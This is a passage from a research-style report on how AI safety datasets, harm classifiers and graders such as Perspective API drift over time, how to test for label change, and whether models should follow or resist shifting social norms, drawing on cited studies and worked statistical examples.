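| Threats | 40 | Flag | Flag | 38 | 38 | 2 |
| Friendly messages | 40 | Allow | Allow | 38 | 2 | 38 |

The two versions of the rule disagree on 120 messages, and the classifier changed its verdict as it should on 66 of them, or 55%. Its accuracy is 87% under the old rule and 82% under the new one. A developer who tested only the new version would see a respectable score and miss that the classifier failed to change its verdict on almost half of those 120 messages.

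The expansion worked for 65% of the insults, but the exemption worked for only 35% of the practical messages, and the classifier flagged most of the rest under both rules. With 40 messages, the true rate for the exemption could plausibly be between 20% and 50%, so the developer should collect more of these messages before comparing two classifiers. The developer should also run each version of the rule twice, with its clauses in a different order the second time. If a tenth of the verdicts change when only the order does, some of the 66 successes are probably due to chance.

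The next step depends on the cause of the errors. If people also disagreed about which practical messages were necessary, the developer should rewrite the exemption. If people found the exemption clear but the classifier still flagged necessary messages, adding a few examples to the prompt is the easiest remedy to try, though Dong and colleagues' results suggest the gain would be small. Training on matched pairs is a stronger remedy, but the developer should hold back different messages for the test.

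A developer can use the same messages to test a chatbot that learned its policy in training. The developer turns each message into a request for help writing it, then compares how much help the chatbot gives before and after retraining.

A developer should also repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes, even if the policy has not. The new rule depends on the word "demeans", and a model trained on newer text may apply that word to milder remarks. A written policy has fixed wording and dated edits, but how its words are applied still depends on the model.

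## How long a safety dataset stays valid

Even a developer who trains models on written rules needs labelled examples to test whether the models follow those rules. The parts of such a dataset go out of date for different reasons.

| Part | How it goes out of date | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Developers fix the failures that the prompts exposed, or the prompts leak into training data | Write new prompts |
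| Vocabulary | People coin words and give old ones new senses | Add recent text |
| List of harms | A new kind of harm has no category | Add a category and report it separately |
| Labels | Raters would now judge the same items differently | Relabel |
| Automated grader | Its owner retrains or withdraws it | Rescore old and new outputs with one version |

Prompts probably become outdated fastest. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, points out that a model can look safe on a fixed set of prompts because its developer has already dealt with them, while users have found new ways to disguise harmful requests. The label on an outdated prompt can still be correct, since a request for help with a bombing is harmful even after every model has learned to refuse that exact wording.

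The other parts of a dataset can become outdated while its prompts still work. The word "gammon" once meant only ham but is now also a political insult, so a classifier that learned only the older meaning may miss the insult. A 2024 test set that followed OpenAI's routine safety tests would have had no category for emotional reliance, which the company added in October 2025. Items can also disappear. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) estimates that about 25% of the tweets in its dataset could no longer be retrieved because users had deleted them, made them private or lost their accounts.

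### Classifiers tested on text from other years

*HALTT* (2026), which introduces a dictionary of hateful terms covering more than a century, reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance when hate speech classifiers were used on text from a different period. According to *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of comment moderation in German, language classifiers can get worse within months. Recent studies also find lower scores on text from other years, but the classifier's age often explains only part of the drop.

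*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of its flags that are right. GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 for posts from 2017 to 0.60 for posts from 2022, and most of the other models' scores also fell.

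Much of that fall may come from a drop in the share of posts that were hateful. One small model in the study never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labeled every post harmless, its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about half to about 30%. GPT-4o would then have found about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 30% to 36%. F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, because false alarms make up more of the flags. On these figures, the drop in the hateful share explains roughly four-fifths of GPT-4o's decline.

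A second experiment in the same paper better isolates the effect of vocabulary. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences, and GPT-4o did so on 9%. Some verdicts might also have changed with a familiar synonym, so these figures are an upper limit on the effect of new words.

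*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) contains 1,000 labelled Persian tweets from each year between 2013 and 2022. A model trained on tweets from 2020 to early 2023 scored 88 out of 100 on the 2022 tweets but only 58 on those from 2013, which predate its training data. A model trained on tweets from every year still showed most of this gap, scoring 64 on 2013 and 90 on 2022. The early tweets had a more varied vocabulary and fewer hateful examples, which would make them harder for any classifier.

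The fastest decline appears in work on harmful memes. In *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected memes from Twitter for each quarter of 2025. Another team's detector, trained to identify harmful memes, was 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate when its training memes came from the quarter before the test memes rather than the same quarter. GPT-4o, guided by descriptions of how people had designed earlier harmful memes, lost at most 2 points and in one quarter gained 5. Each test used only 100 memes, and the trained detector was right only about half the time even on memes from the quarter it was trained on. The result suggests that general models with written guidance lose accuracy more slowly than narrow classifiers, but it needs a larger test.

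None of this shows that people's standards of harm have changed. Bokaei and colleagues had the same three people label all ten years of tweets under one set of guidelines. This is good practice for studying changes in language, but it keeps the labels from reflecting any change in standards. To find out whether the labels are out of date, a developer has to collect new judgements of the same items.

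### What happened to Perspective API's scores

Perspective API shows what can go wrong when the grader changes. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free service in 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, defined as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29.

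RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, is one of the best-known tests built on Perspective. It contains 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, each split in two. A tester prompts a model with the first half of a sentence, and Perspective scores what the model writes next. Text that scores above 0.5 counts as toxic.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023.

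| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

By these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, though the paper's text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts stopped counting as toxic, and only 232 were newly counted as toxic.

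The concept that Perspective measured had therefore narrowed, the opposite of concept creep. Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service from time to time, often without telling users, and retraining alone could have produced the whole change. Nobody had asked people to judge the sentences again, so the change doesn't show that the public had become more tolerant.

The prompts whose scores changed most suggest that Jigsaw was correcting errors. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and one that began "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Few people would have called either toxic in 2020. The prompts whose scores rose most contained obscenities the older version had missed, often inside longer words. These are only the ten largest changes in each direction, so we can't tell from them how many of the other 10,000 were corrections.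 The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common in the prompts that stopped counting as toxic. That fits a fault Jigsaw had found in early versions, which rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic.

The scoring scale may have changed too. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a Perspective score doesn't measure how severe a text is or how many people would object to it. If retraining lowered every score by 0.1, texts that had scored between 0.5 and 0.6 would fall below the 0.5 cutoff and stop counting as toxic, even though the ranking of texts by toxicity stayed the same.

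### How an outdated score changes a ranking

The change in Perspective also affected HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University that had tested 37 language models by early 2023. When a model joined the benchmark, HELM gave it 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, had Perspective score the replies, and kept that score. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved replies.

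After HELM had been running for only about six months, the share of toxic replies had changed for 13 models, and 24 models had changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% toxic to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its replies had not changed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models passed it. Many models had similar scores, so a change of less than two percentage points could move a model 12 places.

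A related problem affected UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic. Its creators compared it with older methods using scores that another team had published in 2021. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA's average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but the older methods' scores fell too, and UDDIA compared somewhat less favorably with them than before.

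Rescoring only the replies can mislead as well. The published set of "toxic" prompts includes thousands that the newer version of Perspective scores as harmless, and harmless prompts tend to draw harmless replies. A tester who keeps the old grouping will therefore get a lower toxicity figure than one who also rescores the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers rescore a fixed control set each time they add a model. If those scores change, the maintainers should rescore every earlier model or mark the old results as outdated.

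### After Perspective closes

Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, so rescoring with it will no longer be possible. Jigsaw gives lower demand for a standalone service as one reason for the shutdown, and says it will not help users move to another tool.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each request, because Perspective doesn't show which version of its model produced a score. The archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, so anyone using it has to get the texts from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

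The archive will let a developer compare a new grader with Perspective on the same texts, but it can't provide a Perspective score for anything a future model writes. To continue a trend, a developer will have to choose another grader and use it to rescore the old models' saved replies. Where the new scores differ from the archived ones, people will need to judge which are right. Matching scores don't prove that the new grader is good, since Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

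The replacements have their own weaknesses. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind the name "latest" in its free moderation service. Open classifiers that take a written policy avoid this problem if the developer keeps a copy of the model, but Hartmann and colleagues note that people rarely track versions of the policy prompt.

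A developer can reasonably use two graders. The first is frozen, with a fixed policy and threshold, and lets the developer compare this year's model with earlier ones. Without it, the developer can't tell whether a better score comes from the model or the grader. The second follows the current harm standard and helps the developer decide whether to release the model. The developer needs it because the frozen grader on its own would eventually test every model against a standard the company no longer uses.

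### Records to keep from the start

Few creators of safety tests seem to plan for what happens when the tests go out of date. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built such tests. Only one updated his regularly, and he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expected its prompts to leak into training data. The other four had not updated their tests since publishing them and had no plans to. One of them had meant to, but never learned whether anyone was using his test. Five people recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts can't represent the field, but their main reasons for not updating, cost and a lack of feedback, plausibly apply to others.

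A developer can make later checks much cheaper by keeping five records:

- the date on which someone wrote each item, and the date of each rating
- the exact guidelines that raters had, including their examples
- every individual rating, with an account of how the developer recruited the raters
- the version, prompt and threshold of any automated grader
- the full text of the item and of any model's reply, where privacy and copyright permit.

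The labeling guidelines matter because a change in instructions alone can make new labels differ from old ones. Individual ratings show whether an item was already borderline when it was first labeled.

Detailed categories are worth keeping. *It's Not Just Hate* merges several rare labels, including dehumanisation and serious threats, into one called "hostility". It warns that annotators might have judged the tweets differently if asked about hostility directly, and it also releases the original labels. A later developer who wants only the threats can use those labels to find them, which would be impossible with the merged label alone.

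### Testing whether the labels have changed

Suppose a developer labelled a dataset in 2023 and now draws 500 items from it at random. A new panel, recruited in the same way and given the 2023 guidelines, relabels them without seeing the original labels. The new labels differ on 70 items (14%), but that total doesn't show whether the new panel is stricter than the first.

McNemar's test compares the two directions of change. Let *b* be the number of items that went from harmless to harmful, and *c* the number that went from harmful to harmless:

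statistic = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If changes in either direction are equally likely, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When 40 items became harmful and 30 became harmless, the statistic is 10² / 70, or 1.4, which is well within the range of chance. A split of 60 to 10 gives 50² / 70, or 35.7, which chance would almost never produce. With 70 changes, the most even split that exceeds 3.84 is 44 to 26.

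Labels often change without a clear trend even when the same person labels an item twice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators each unknowingly relabelled 80 items and gave the same label to 61 and 67 of them. The first annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to another label. The second changed two to "annoying" and none from it, so neither had clearly become more easily annoyed. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labelled techniques of social influence twice agreed with themselves at an average of only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and with one another at about 0.32.

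A lopsided split is harder to interpret than the formula suggests, because the test treats each item as separate evidence even though one strict rater can push hundreds of labels in the same direction. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports a labelling round in which a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. A developer who had replaced the returning annotators with people like the new one could have mistaken the higher rate for a change in society.

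The developer therefore needs a second new panel, recruited in the same year and the same way as the first. Disagreement between these two panels can't come from the passage of time, so it shows how much disagreement to expect just from choosing different people. The table gives four invented results for the same 500 items.

| 2023 panel against first new panel | McNemar statistic | The two new panels against each other | Likely explanation |
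|---|---|---|---|
| 70 changes, 40 to harmful and 30 to harmless | 1.4 | 65 differences, split 35 to 30 | Ordinary disagreement |
| 70 changes, 60 to harmful and 10 to harmless | 35.7 | 65 differences, split 35 to 30 | A stricter standard |
| 70 changes, 60 to harmful and 10 to harmless | 35.7 | 65 differences, split 57 to 8 | One panel that happens to be strict |
| 70 changes, 40 to harmful and 30 to harmless | 1.4 | 20 differences, split 11 to 9 | A standard that expanded for some cases and narrowed for others |

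In the second row, the developer should also check that the other new panel is stricter than the 2023 one. The change in the last row is easy to miss because the share of harmful items barely changes. But 70 changes are far more than the 20 that separate two panels today, so people probably judge some items differently now. Sorting the 70 by category might show that people now consider insults harmful and swearing acceptable.

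Two panels can still share a bias, for instance if the company that supplies raters has started recruiting younger people. More panels, or panels from a second supplier, would reduce that risk. Timing may also matter. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), agreement was 0.98 when annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of one another and 0.33 lower when they were more than a day apart. The long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the annotators had heavy academic workloads, so fatigue could also explain the lower agreement. Both new panels should therefore work on the same days and under similar conditions.

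The choice of items depends on what the developer wants to know. A random sample can be used to estimate what share of labels in the whole dataset would change, which is about 14% based on the 500 items. The anchor set described earlier consists mostly of borderline items, so it detects a small shift sooner but would overstate that percentage. A developer who has the resources for both should report the results separately.

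### Relabel, rescore or retire

A clear shift in the sample doesn't always require relabeling everything. If 45 of the 60 newly harmful items concern harassment, the developer can relabel the harassment category first and leave the others until a larger sample shows a problem in them.

Letting a model choose which labels to review saves human work but can bias the result. *Digital Guardians* (2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with the existing labels on about 1,600 German newspaper comments, and three people then judged the 314 disputed comments without seeing either verdict. They sided with GPT-4o in about 64% of cases, and the share of comments labeled as hate speech rose from 20.7% to 25.2%. The review was meant to correct mistakes, so the rise isn't evidence that the norm had changed. Nobody reviewed the comments on which GPT-4o and the existing label agreed, so any mistake the two shared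 stayed in the data. Reviewing a random sample of those comments would have shown how common such mistakes were.

The test shows only that the panels' standard has changed, so before using the new labels, the developer has to answer the four questions about newly recognised harms to decide whether the change is justified. If the developer wants to keep its 2023 standard, it should keep the old labels and give raters clearer guidelines. If it adopts the new standard, it should store the new labels beside the old ones, with their dates, and rescore earlier models so that their results can be compared with newer ones.

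Retiring a dataset is better than relabelling it when new labels wouldn't solve the problem. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to withdraw all or part of a test. The reasons include leaked items, scores too high to distinguish between models, widespread labelling errors and changes in the meaning of a task or its labels. The researchers recommend a public notice that explains the reason, names the affected version, suggests an alternative and tells readers how to interpret past results. They don't set thresholds, such as how many wrong labels are too many, and regard the list as guidance that will develop with experience.

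Retired prompts can still be useful. If every recent model passes an old set of prompts, the set can't rank them, but a new model that fails 5% of it probably has a fault. The developer can therefore keep running the old set as a basic check and stop citing it as evidence of progress.

### Which data should last longest

The original texts, individual ratings and guidelines should stay useful longer than any label derived from them. With these records, a developer can recalculate a label from old ratings under a new threshold or ask a new panel about an old text, which isn't possible with only a single, undated label of harmful or harmless.

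Labels for severe and concretely described harms should last longest. Few raters would dispute them, so even a large change in the threshold for harm would rarely reverse them. Labels for mild insults, jokes about groups and slang will probably become outdated sooner. This prediction follows from how concepts expand, but researchers have not yet tested it by relabelling severe and mild items over many years. Labels for severe harms can also change for reasons unrelated to the concept of harm, as when doctors learn more about a drug discussed in a dangerous medical answer.

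The evidence doesn't support a single number of years for which safety datasets stay valid. The specially trained meme detector did worse after one quarter, HELM's ranking was out of date within about six months, and the review of psychiatric diagnosis found no general loosening of criteria over three decades. These figures describe different things (a classifier, a grader and a set of written rules), so an average would be meaningless. Even within one dataset, the prompts might be useless after a year while most of the labels are still sound.

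A fixed date for checking the data is easier to defend. A developer could relabel a sample once a year, and sooner if the guidelines, the supplier of raters or the population of users changes. The automated grader needs a check on its control set before every comparison between models, since its owner may have changed the grader since the last one. If the labels in a category stay the same across two or three yearly samples, the developer can check that category less often and spend the money on categories where labels are changing.

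## Whether models should follow or resist changes in norms

Suppose a developer finds that most people now count a single public insult as harassment, and has ruled out label drift and unusual panels as explanations. The developer then has to decide whether to change what the model refuses to match this view or keep the earlier standard. The same question arises when people stop objecting to something, and an argument that seems sound when concepts of harm expand can look much worse when they narrow.

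On 7 January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, narrowed its policy on hateful conduct. It began letting users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious discourse on these subjects, and it dropped a ban on describing women as household objects. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that some of the old restrictions were out of touch with mainstream discourse. The policy governs posts, not chatbot answers, but a safety filter trained on the decisions of Meta's moderators would reflect the change.

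In February OpenAI loosened its Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* promised freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against "real harm". Applying these phrases requires first judging which restrictions are arbitrary and which harms are real.

Neither change rested mainly on new evidence of what is harmful. The claim that gay people are mentally ill is old, and Meta justified its change by pointing to how people talk, not to research showing that the claim no longer hurt anyone. Meta's change was a value judgement under the questions for judging a changed standard.

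### The case for following

If a developer never updates its harm standard, millions of users are held to the judgements of the people who wrote it and labelled the data. Following current opinion would give those users some say and make the standard more legitimate. In practice, though, "current opinion" usually means the views of a panel of raters, and the choice of raters can determine what gets labelled harmful. A majority can also be wrong about how its words affect a minority.

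The argument from legitimacy supports narrowing concepts of harm as much as expanding them. If majority opinion justifies training a model to refuse requests for a single insult, it would also justify training one to write claims that gay people are mentally ill, if most people came to accept such claims. Someone who accepts only the first conclusion is relying on something other than majority opinion, perhaps a belief that the targets of abuse have a right to protection. Zuckerberg was arguing from legitimacy when he appealed to mainstream discourse, although what people say in public is a poor measure of what most of them think.

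Norms also change because societies learn. Krauthammer's 1993 complaint about the growing attention to child abuse and date rape now looks badly wrong, and a model held to the norms of an earlier period might dismiss people who reported either. But in hindsight, the changes that people still endorse stand out, so past successes don't show that the latest change is also an improvement. Learning can also justify narrowing what counts as harmful. Early versions of Jigsaw's Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and Jigsaw was right to correct them. Moral learning therefore supports following the changes that someone can explain, whether they broaden or narrow the concept of harm, rather than every change.

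If a widely used model keeps presenting one period's values as correct and users adopt them, mistakes that people would otherwise have corrected may persist. Researchers call this value lock-in. Having models follow changes in norms is only a partial remedy, because a model that repeats what most people believe today may strengthen those beliefs too, whether they reflect a recently relaxed norm or an old taboo.

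### The case for resisting

Broadening the definition of a harm may make that harm seem less serious, as Dakin and colleagues found. Grading severity within each category avoids much of this dilution, so the risk is a better reason to label carefully than to keep the old standard. This risk also arises only when definitions expand. When they narrow and a rule stops covering mild insults, for example, users may come to see those insults as acceptable.

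Some changes in norms don't last, and a developer who follows each one will have to revise the model again when opinion swings back. But waiting can hurt people. If a norm changes in response to a real injury, such as blackmail with realistic fake images, a year's delay leaves more victims. Delay also hurts gay users if the old rule wrongly blocks them from describing themselves. The chance that a change won't last is a reason to wait for a limited time, and the wait should be shorter when delay does more damage.

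Governments, advertisers and campaigners can change a standard without persuading anyone. Critics saw Meta's revision as a concession to Donald Trump, who returned to the presidency 13 days later, while Meta presented it as a return to free expression. Motives are hard to prove, and a policy adopted under pressure can still be right. Keeping the old rules is also a political choice, because those rules favour somebody too. A fairer response is to require written reasons for every change, whether the request comes from activists or a new government.

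Developers can most easily justify resisting an apparent change in norms when the norms themselves have not changed. Ratings can shift because raters widen categories as clear cases become rare, because a new panel differs from the old one, or because a retrained grader changes thousands of scores at once. Anchor sets and second panels can detect many of these artefacts. If the change still appears after these checks, a developer needs another reason to resist it.

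### Rules that work in only one direction

A developer might decide to follow changes that expand the concept of harm and ignore those that narrow it, reasoning that missing a harm is worse than refusing too much. This is plausible for help with biological weapons, where one wrong answer could do far more damage than many needless refusals. It is much less plausible for insults, where a stricter rule may turn away a victim who wants help quoting abuse in a complaint.

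A rule that follows changes in only one direction also turns random sampling error into drift in that direction. Suppose 40% of the population would always flag a certain set of borderline messages, and a developer estimates this figure from a yearly sample with a standard error of 3 percentage points. After ten samples, a developer who adopts only each new highest estimate would, on average, be using a figure of about 44.6%. One who adopts only each new lowest estimate would be using about 35.4%.

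Anyone defending a one-way rule therefore has to defend it for a specific harm and show that errors in one direction are much worse than errors in the other. It isn't enough that past expansions of other concepts turned out well.

### Following beliefs or following reasons

A model that follows people's beliefs changes its verdicts when enough people change theirs, while a model that follows reasons changes its verdicts when someone produces evidence or an argument that justifies it, even if few people have heard it. When research first linked second-hand smoke to disease, a model that follows reasons would have changed its advice straight away, but one that follows beliefs would have changed only after enough of the public accepted the link.

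Reasons are difficult to recover from verdicts alone. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people, who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

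Some participants came to rely more heavily on the factor they considered most important, such as how many years of life a patient would gain. They might have been tired, or have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but the choices look the same in both cases. The researchers also trained simple models to predict each person's answers. For one common type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Because their study covers only days, it measures the noise in moral judgements better than lasting change.

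If raters who flag single insults say that such messages drive people out of group chats, the developer can look for evidence that this happens. If they say only that insults are distasteful, there is no such claim to check, and the developer should treat the stricter rule as a value judgement.

For some harms, what people believe is part of the evidence. "Gammon" insults someone only because people understand it as an insult. A developer should follow usage on what a word means, including when a group reclaims a slur and it loses its force. But a change in the threshold for refusing should need reasons of its own. The developer's staff usually judge those reasons, and they cannot determine from a study how much restriction is justified to prevent a given amount of distress.

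### Learning moral change from historical text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for whether a model could learn how norms change and use that to anticipate better ones. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. They then trained two sizes of Llama 3, an open model, on the text of each century from the 13th to the 21st. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of each period. To compare the models' values, the researchers asked them 5,104 questions and summarised the answers on 19 scales covering moral dilemmas, values and worldviews.

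Another model is tested by having it learn from the preferences of each century's stand-in in turn. The first task is to keep up with the current century's values, and the second is to predict later ones. In the third, coevolution, the stand-in is also retrained on the tested model's answers, so each influences the other.

A developer could train the tested model on the latest preferences, or extend the past trend and train on the projected preferences. The table shows results for one training method, direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

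| Task | Latest preferences | Simple projection | More complex projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up with current values | 7.03 | 6.95 | 6.68 |
| Predict later values | 31.68 | 31.33 | 30.07 |
| Coevolve with the stand-in | 36.65 | 36.54 | 38.96 |

Projection did slightly worse than using the latest preferences, even at predicting later values. Only the complex version helped, and only in the coevolution task. With a reward model, complex projection did best on the first two tasks, but both kinds of projection damaged the model so badly in the third that the researchers couldn't score it. They call the results exploratory and report that the stand-ins reflected real historical trends only weakly. This may be partly because Llama 3 had learned from modern text before it saw any from the 13th century. Nearly all the text is also in English.

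A deeper limitation is that the scoring treats whatever came later as progress, although the researchers wanted to avoid assuming which direction counts as progress. In the prediction and coevolution tasks, a model scores better the closer it brings values to those of later centuries. If people had become crueller, a model that anticipated the cruelty would have scored best. Likewise, a developer who had predicted Meta's revision in 2024 would have been right about the policy without knowing whether to copy it.

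### Feedback between models and their users

The coevolution task reflects a practical worry that a developer who follows users' beliefs may be following beliefs they got from its own model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this feedback loop can entrench false beliefs. Suppose a user half-believes that sarcasm is abuse and says so to a chatbot. The developer trains the next version on such conversations, and the new version repeats the view. The user then takes this as independent confirmation, although the model learned the view from conversations like theirs.

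In their mathematical model, *N* − 1 users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each user's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group becomes confident in a false answer when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. At or below the threshold, everyone's own observations eventually lead them to the truth.

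This result depends on how the AI combines users' beliefs. If it averaged them, giving each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, the group would pass the threshold only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. The model also requires that a true answer exist. The question of whether one insult is harassment may not have one, in which case the loop would reduce the variety of opinion without making anyone mistaken.

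The researchers next simulated the loop with 100 agents played by a small commercial language model. Each agent held an opinion on one of four political or social topics from a Reddit debating forum. In every round, an "authority" played by the same model summarised the group's opinions, and the agents then updated theirs. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. But the agents had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and language models may be easier to persuade than people.

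The same team looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, kept those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

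The turning points are suggestive, but the researchers don't know what caused them. People may have used the new versions for different tasks. The measure also tracks which subjects users raise, not what they think about them. Two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides count as raising the same subject, so opinions could converge or diverge without changing the score.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a personal assistant that learns its user's values and then reinforces them. In their mathematical model, the values that suit society change at a steady speed *v*. The user adapts to them at rate *w*, the assistant pulls the user back towards its picture of their past values with strength α, and it updates that picture at rate λ. The user ends up behind by

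lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + α/λ)

At the researchers' default settings, *v* is 0.002, *w* is 0.05, and α and λ are both 0.1. The lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 0.048. If institutions follow public opinion, the assistant slows them down as well.

This is a clear argument against an AI model that never updates, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues treat society's current demands as the right target, so adapting to them always helps in their analysis. They acknowledge that resisting a social change can be a moral necessity. Their proposed remedy is for the assistant to reduce its influence as the user's values move away from what the environment rewards, but somebody would have to measure the right values. In an extension, they add a developer's constitution that pulls all users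 towards one set of values, which erodes differences between communities even when people have little influence on one another.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) offers a more practical response to double counting by training models to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In a simulated loop, each round added one report from an AI and up to three people repeating it. Across two families of models, the training reduced three measures of drift and error by an average of 65% to 91%. Nobody has shown that it works with real users, but the same principle applies to labels. A developer who sees that a norm has moved should check whether the raters used a chatbot or learned from model-written examples, because their agreement with the model may not be independent evidence.

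### Do chatbots already change moral judgements?

People change their moral judgements in response to a chatbot's advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies of everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In the first, participants rated advice as more trustworthy when it was attributed to a human philosopher, but it was equally persuasive when labelled as coming from an AI. In the second, participants followed a real language model's moral advice to the same extent whether its earlier answers to them had been sensible or irrelevant.

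In the third study, advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each answer if it seems good enough. A developer therefore can't assume that users who adopt a model's view of harm have weighed the case for it. The studies make one step in the lock-in argument more plausible, but they measured immediate responses, so they don't show that a chatbot can change a society's norms over years.

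Chatbots may also present different cultures as more alike than they are. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, gave GPT-4o-mini questions from two international surveys about whether acts such as divorce, bribery and political violence can be justified. They asked in the languages used in each country and compared its answers with those of the country's population. The model's answers varied by language, but they differed less between Western countries and the rest of the world than the survey answers did. Differences within each of those groups were about the same as in the surveys or slightly larger.

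GPT-4o-mini flattened differences between countries unevenly. It condemned bribery and fare-dodging almost everywhere, but its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's answers did. The model is old, and Vicario and colleagues tested its answers but did not test whether users come to agree with them.

Other work suggests that models don't simply reproduce the average Western opinion. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared many models with a representative sample of Americans and found that the models' moral priorities differed from people's, with larger differences in more capable models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models agree with the majority in dilemmas about self-driving cars, but make almost the same choice every time even where people are divided. If 60% of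 people favor one option and a model picks it nearly every time, its answers match the majority view but hide the minority's, as happens when labels are decided by majority vote.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. They expect to revise it and concede that parts may look deeply wrong in retrospect. They ask Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the constitution gives reasons for its instructions, which should help staff and outsiders notice when a reason no longer holds.

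Some rules are meant to stay fixed. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports a move from rigid rules towards principles, alongside hard constraints such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. The constitution also credits several Claude models as contributors. People led the writing, but earlier models had some influence on a document used to train future ones, which is a small case of the feedback loop.

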